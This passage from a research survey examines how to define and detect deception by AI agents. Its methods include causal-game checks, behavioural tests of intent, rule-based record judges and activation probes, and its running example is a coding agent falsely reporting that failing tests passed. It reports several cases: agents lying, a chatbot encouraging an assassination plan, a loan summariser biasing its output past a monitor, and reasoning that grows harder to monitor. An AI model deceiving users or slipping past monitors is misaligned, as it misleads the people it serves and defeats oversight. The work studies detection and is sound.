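
The test-report game has two settings, one where the tests pass and one where they fail. Suppose the two agents play the equilibrium described earlier, the reference policy is honest reporting, and φ is the proposition that the tests passed. If the tests pass, φ is true, so there is no deception. If they fail, all four conditions hold, so the program returns "deceptive".

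The definition requires that the deceiver doesn't believe the false proposition, which in the war game is that the signaller is strong. In discussing the game, the paper says instead that a weak signaller doesn't believe it is weak, which is also true but is not what the definition requires.

The check is *sound*, meaning that every policy it labels "deceptive" is deceptive by the definition, and *complete*, meaning that it finds every deceptive policy. It has both properties because the program tries every setting and, in a small game, can compute whether each condition is met.

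Trying every setting soon becomes impractical because each added binary chance variable doubles the number of settings. A game with 20 such variables has 1,048,576 settings, and a realistic model of a coding job would need far more variables. The paper suggests sampling settings at random, which would keep the check sound but make it incomplete. If all 1,048,576 settings are equally likely and the agent deceives in only one of them, 10,000 random draws will miss it about 99 times out of 100.

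The program also checks only one proposition at a time, so someone has to guess what the target might be wrong about. This is easy when the agent says something false, but a palter misleads the target about something the agent never said. Checking every proposition is infeasible, since 20 binary variables allow $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different ones.

### Keeping a learning agent honest

The paper uses the check as a *shield* during training. The agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, the agent adopts it only if it passes the check. The paper compares this with *path-specific objectives*, a method that removes the deceiver's influence on the target during training by deleting the arrow from the deceiver's decision to the target's.

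The first of the two test games is the war game. The second is about guessing a number, but can be retold with a bug that is equally likely to be in any of three files. The agent knows which file contains the bug and names a file to the user, who then chooses one to inspect and gains if she finds the bug. The agent usually gains from this too, but one time in ten it would gain more if she inspected the next file along. Even if the agent misleads her every time this happens, its advice is right nine times out of ten, so she does best to follow it.

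| Method | War game | Three-file game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive, with the highest payoff | Deceptive, with the highest payoff |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Deleting the arrow works in the war game because the signaller still gains from acting according to its type. In the three-file game, the agent can gain only through the user's choice, so once it can't influence her, every policy is equally good for it and it has no reason to tell her where the bug is. Path-specific objectives prevent teaching and honest persuasion as well as deception, whereas the shield rejects only deceptive policies.

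The shield depends heavily on where it starts, because each policy it accepts becomes the reference for judging the next. Suppose it starts in the test-report game with an agent that always reports a failure. That agent never gives the user a false belief that the tests passed, so it seems safe. But compared with this policy, always reporting a pass doesn't count as intending to influence her, as we saw earlier, so the shield would accept the lying policy. To avoid this, it needs to start from an honest policy, not just one that passes the check.

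The paper describes the work as a proof of concept. Each game lasts a single step, the target's policy is fixed, and the best policies are easy to find by hand. Nobody knows whether the shield would reliably find a good policy in a harder game.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two coding agents each send the same user a hundred reports on the same builds, stating each time that the tests passed. The first agent wants the code to ship. The second ends every job with that sentence out of habit, whatever happened. Their messages, logs and releases are identical, but by the causal-game definition only the first agent deceived the user, because the second didn't intend anything.

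A longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. Nor would changing the test results, since both agents report a pass either way. To tell them apart, an auditor has to change something that matters to one agent and not to the other:

| Situation, when the tests fail | Agent that wants the code shipped | Agent with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| The user will decide after reading the report | Reports a pass | Reports a pass |
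| The code will ship whatever the report says | Reports a failure | Reports a pass |

In the second situation, lying gains the first agent nothing, so it tells the truth.

One such change tests only one motive. An agent that lies to win praise would keep reporting a pass even when the code is certain to ship, so it would look like the agent with the habit. The auditor would have to remove the praise as well. Existing records may contain a suitable comparison, for example if a manager had already promised some builds to a customer. But those builds might differ from the others in other ways, such as having been tested less, so a deliberate experiment is better evidence.

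Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One can find out more by watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If its behaviour doesn't change, it has probably just learned a habit.

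Smith and colleagues give a harder example from AI. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second model that decided on them, and rewarded the first model when the decisions favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been planning to hide something from the monitor, or it may only have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely, but say it would take further experiments to tell.

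### Writing in the beliefs by hand

One way to analyse a conversation without experiments is to assume what each speaker believes. Brännström and colleagues do this for manipulation, which they define by a change of belief, concealment and intent. They treat a conversation as a set of arguments that support or attack one another. What the speakers say is observable, and each speaker also has a set of beliefs that Brännström and colleagues call non-observable.

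The example is based on a man who went to prison after a chatbot encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He tells the chatbot he thinks his purpose is to assassinate her, and it answers that this is very wise. When he asks why, it replies that he is very well trained. In the model, his belief that this is his purpose has a strength between 0 and 1, and he counts as believing it if the strength is above 0.3.

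| Step | Strength of his belief | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| He states his purpose | 0.2 | He is lying, since he doesn't believe it yet |
| The chatbot calls it wise | 0.2 | The chatbot is lying, but he comes to believe it |
| He asks why | 0.8 | The chatbot's approval has convinced him of his purpose |
| The chatbot says he is well trained | 0.4 | The chatbot is bluffing, and his question has made him doubt its approval |
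| The conversation ends | 0.8 | The answer has removed his doubt, so the manipulation succeeded |

The chatbot conceals something in the sense that the user takes its last remark as an answer to his question and doesn't see that the remark is meant to restore his belief that the plan is wise.

The model explains step by step how a few short replies could change someone's mind, but it can't show that the chatbot lied. That conclusion follows because the modeller assumed that the chatbot disbelieved its own statement that the plan was wise. Without that assumption, the same words would be a bluff, and if the chatbot were assumed to believe the statement, they would be sincere. The modeller also assumed, quite strangely, that the man's opening statement was a lie.

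The definition of intent is also too broad. The chatbot counts as intending the man to believe something if it believes he *will* believe it. By this standard, speakers intend every misunderstanding they foresee. Brännström and colleagues plan to analyse collections of real conversations automatically, which will require some way of inferring beliefs from words.

### Judging the record without mental states

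Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, leave out beliefs and intentions altogether. Their system uses a language model to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about what an agent did, such as whether a tool returned an error and whether the agent told the user about any problem. Fixed formulas then combine the answers, and an automated theorem prover works out the verdict. The formula for concealing a tool failure is

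$$\text{error}\wedge\text{substantive}\wedge\neg\text{disclosed}$$

The formula classifies an agent as deceptive when a tool fails and the agent still gives a substantive answer without mentioning the failure. In one test, an agent had to summarise a document on media ethics but couldn't open the file, and it wrote a polished memo about three ethical dilemmas anyway. The formula classified this as deceptive, but a language model that judged the whole record at once classified it as honest.

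Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks, each in two versions, one with working tools and one with broken tools. With Claude 4.5 Opus answering the questions, the system classified between 90 and 97 per cent of the records correctly, depending on which agent had produced them. When the same model judged the records directly, it got 61 to 71 per cent right. A judge with 7 billion parameters was over 90 per cent accurate on agents ten times its size.

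These figures partly reflect how the researchers labelled the records. When the tools were broken, the researchers counted an agent as deceptive if it gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem, which is almost exactly the formula's condition. The results therefore show that the system applies its rule reliably, but they are weaker evidence that the rule identifies deception.

An honest mistake can satisfy the formulas. One of them covers agents that open a file on the right topic, don't find the information they need, and answer anyway without saying so. Suppose the coding agent opens yesterday's log and sincerely reports that today's tests passed. If the judge notices the date on the log, the agent meets every condition.

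The system can classify an agent as deceptive even when the agent makes no mistake. If an agent's first attempt to open the log produces an error and its second succeeds, it may report the results accurately without mentioning the first attempt. This meets the system's criteria for deception because a tool has returned an error, the answer is substantive, and the agent has disclosed no problem.

The formulas don't detect the lie in the original example, where the coding agent opened the right log, read that the tests had failed, and said they had passed. Each formula requires a failed tool, an irrelevant file, missing information, or an invention after the agent has admitted a problem. None of these applies here, unless the judge mistakes the word "failed" in the log for a tool error. A new formula for messages that contradict the log would detect this lie, but it would also flag an agent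 that had misread the log.

A rule based only on the record can't distinguish a lie from a mistake when both leave the same record. For some purposes, the distinction doesn't matter. A user deciding whether to ship needs to know if the evidence fails to support the report, regardless of whether the agent lied or was careless. Anyone can also read the formulas and dispute them, and applying them requires only the record.

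### Checking a system before anyone uses it

*Model checking* automatically verifies that a formula is true in every possible run of a system. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that model checking is possible for a logic with operators for knowledge, counterfactuals and time, as long as the system has finitely many states.

The logic is designed to check whether people can find out why something happened to them. For example, suppose someone applies for jobs and gets an offer only when their characteristics match the recruiter's preferences. The requirement is that an applicant who gets no offer should know what different characteristics would have led to one. A system that reveals the preferences after each decision meets this requirement. If the system keeps the preferences secret, the applicant knows only that something should have been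 different.

The logic also settles a problem from the earlier discussion of counterfactual knowledge. The user complains that she would have known the tests failed if the agent had been honest:

$$\text{Honest} \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} K_b\neg p$$

To evaluate this, we find the most similar run in which the agent is honest, then consider every run that would look the same to the user. The user doesn't automatically learn that the agent is honest, so this logic avoids the wrong answer that Barbero and colleagues' logic gave when the tests had passed.

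The result depends on which runs count as most similar, which the modeller has to specify. We should compare runs by the test results and the agent's honesty, but not by its report. If we included the report, then when an agent falsely reports that failed tests passed, a run in which the tests did pass and an honest agent said so could also count as one of the most similar, because the report is the same. Finkbeiner and Siber likewise compare runs of the hiring system by what the applicant and recruiter choose, not by whether there is an offer.

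A developer could use the logic to require trustworthy reports. With q for "the agent says the tests passed", and □ meaning "at every moment", the requirement is

$$\Box\big(q\rightarrow K_b(\neg p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg q)\big)$$

Suppose we require that whenever the agent says the tests passed, the user knows it wouldn't have said so if they had failed. A system that meets this requirement never falsely reports a pass, so nobody needs to examine the agent's beliefs or intentions. But the requirement doesn't rule out palters, which are true statements meant to mislead, and the logic has no operator for false belief.

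Model checking can also take extremely long, because the time required by the current method grows as a tower of exponentials that gets taller as more knowledge and counterfactual operators are nested. But Finkbeiner and Siber point out that useful requirements have few nested operators. A greater obstacle is that nobody has a manageable finite model of what a language model will write. It may be more realistic to verify the software around the agent, for example to check that the original log always reaches the user and that the agent can't edit it.

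### Reading a model's internal activity

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and this sometimes reveals what they are trying to do. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words.

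The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that computes a score from some of the numbers inside a model as the model processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train a probe on examples they have already labelled honest or deceptive.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. They avoided disputes about intention by looking for *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false. This definition leaves out palters. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines information from several layers of the model and from many words.

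The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden second task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer "No" or "Yes" on the agent's behalf. They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers to measure how suspicious the action was.

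The best probe gave a randomly chosen harmful action a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.7 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 98.0 per cent on another. The best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning did so 97.7 and 97.6 per cent of the time. The probe was only slightly more accurate, but it costs far less to run.

Another test resembles the case of the two coding agents. Two models denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, and nobody could have told from the text which model was lying. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

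This is impressive, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two coding agents. The two models differed in what was true of them and, presumably, in what they believed, whereas the coding agents differ in *why* they say that the tests passed. Both agents have read the failing log and may represent the failure internally, so a probe for knowing falsehoods might flag both.

A probe's warnings are also hard to act on when lies are rare. Suppose a probe did equally well on a coding agent's reports, and 100 out of 100,000 reports were lies. It would catch 94 of the lies but also flag about 3,000 honest reports, so only one warning in 33 would be correct. It could still help people decide which reports to check by hand.

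Results vary widely with the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined 2,000 linear probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all types of deception improved the score by only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.108 when the best probe was chosen for each type in hindsight. This suggests that a model's internal activity differs from one kind of deception to another.

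*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests whether linear probes are too simple for the task. It compares them with probes that combine features in more complicated ways, and includes one designed to separate whether a sentence is true from whether it contains a negation. The detector that failed on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" may have confused the two. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes worked well in a hidden-goal test where other researchers had found probes ineffective, which gives some reason to prefer more powerful probes and more varied training data.

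Even so, their data are mostly artificial. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, and only 5.5 per cent include reasoning. The agents in the computer tasks pursued hidden aims because the researchers told them to.

### Where the labels come from

To test a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that there are too few clear examples of *strategic* deception, in which a system causes a false belief to achieve a goal. Labelling an example as strategic requires knowing what the system believes and wants, which the detector was supposed to help researchers find out.

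Many apparent examples of deception are doubtful. In one test, the user says they will build a biological weapon if the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and tells it to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer, which looks like an attempt to mislead the user. But it frequently went on to explain that it had done this to disrupt the user's plan, which a model trying to fool someone would be unlikely to reveal.

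In another case, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept to this identity so firmly that they think the prompt may have changed its beliefs about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it said it was Qwen.

A model's written reasoning can provide clearer labels, because it sometimes includes an explicit statement that the model will deceive someone. But if all the deceptive examples come from such cases, a detector might succeed just by recognising deception that is spelled out in the reasoning. Researchers couldn't tell whether it would also work on deception that isn't.

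Researchers could use the formal definitions to test deception probes in small games. They could train simple neural networks to play games like the test-report game, label each network with the deception check, and test probes against those labels. The labels would be correct by definition, but a probe that works on a tiny network might not work on a language model.

For language models, the definitions are more useful as instructions for an experiment. To label a coding agent's false report, researchers could repeat the job in three changed versions:

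- The log shows that the tests passed. Comparing the reports shows whether the agent acts as though it knows the results.
- The code will ship whatever the agent says. If the agent now admits the failures, it was lying to get the code shipped.
- The user sees the true results before she decides. If she holds the code back, she had shipped it because she thought the tests passed.

Because language models behave partly at random, each version needs many runs. Running the original job and its three changed versions 100 times each would take 400 runs for a single label. Labelling as many examples as Hollinsworth and colleagues used would take about 65 million runs.

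Their own labels are much easier to produce. In their training data, a model counts as believing a statement if the text it is given contains clear evidence for that statement, such as a test log. They also accept as evidence of belief that the model's training required it to take the statement as true, or that the model makes the statement when researchers remove a pressure to deny it while changing as little else as possible.

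The last of these is close to the behavioural test of intention, because it also shows that the pressure was a reason for the false statement. But as with MASK, the model may only have been following an instruction.

The choice of definition makes a large difference to the labels. Here is how three of them would classify a coding agent's report to a user who then ships buggy code:

| What the agent did | Causal-game definition | Zhou and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
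|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failing log and said the tests passed, to get the code shipped | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Knowing falsehood |
| Did the same out of habit | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Knowing falsehood |
| Opened yesterday's log by mistake and reported it sincerely | Not deceptive | Deceptive | No knowing falsehood |
| Said truthfully that the login tests passed, so that she would assume they all had | Deceptive | Not deceptive | No knowing falsehood |

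The causal-game definition gives the most sensible answers, but it needs the most information. Labels based on it would also reproduce the faults described earlier, such as counting an open offer of a discount as deception.

Smith and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty for any method that relies on changing the situation. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can learn something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we may be unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. Changing the prompt to test one can alter the other, or lead the model to treat the situation as fiction.

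They suggest agents that take actions may be easier to interpret than chatbots. When a chatbot makes two conflicting statements, it is unclear which one it believes, whereas a coding agent's repair work can reveal what it knew.

Accurate labels still wouldn't guarantee that a probe could work. Smith and colleagues imagine a system that is an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies might count as deceptive by an outside standard, but they need not share any feature in the stored data that a probe could find. More realistically, a chess program may often play a certain kind of attack and find each one by searching through possible moves, without representing that kind of attack anywhere. The causal-game definition is about what an agent would do in different situations, so agents that satisfy it could work completely differently inside. A probe trained on some of them might fail to detect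 deception in the others.
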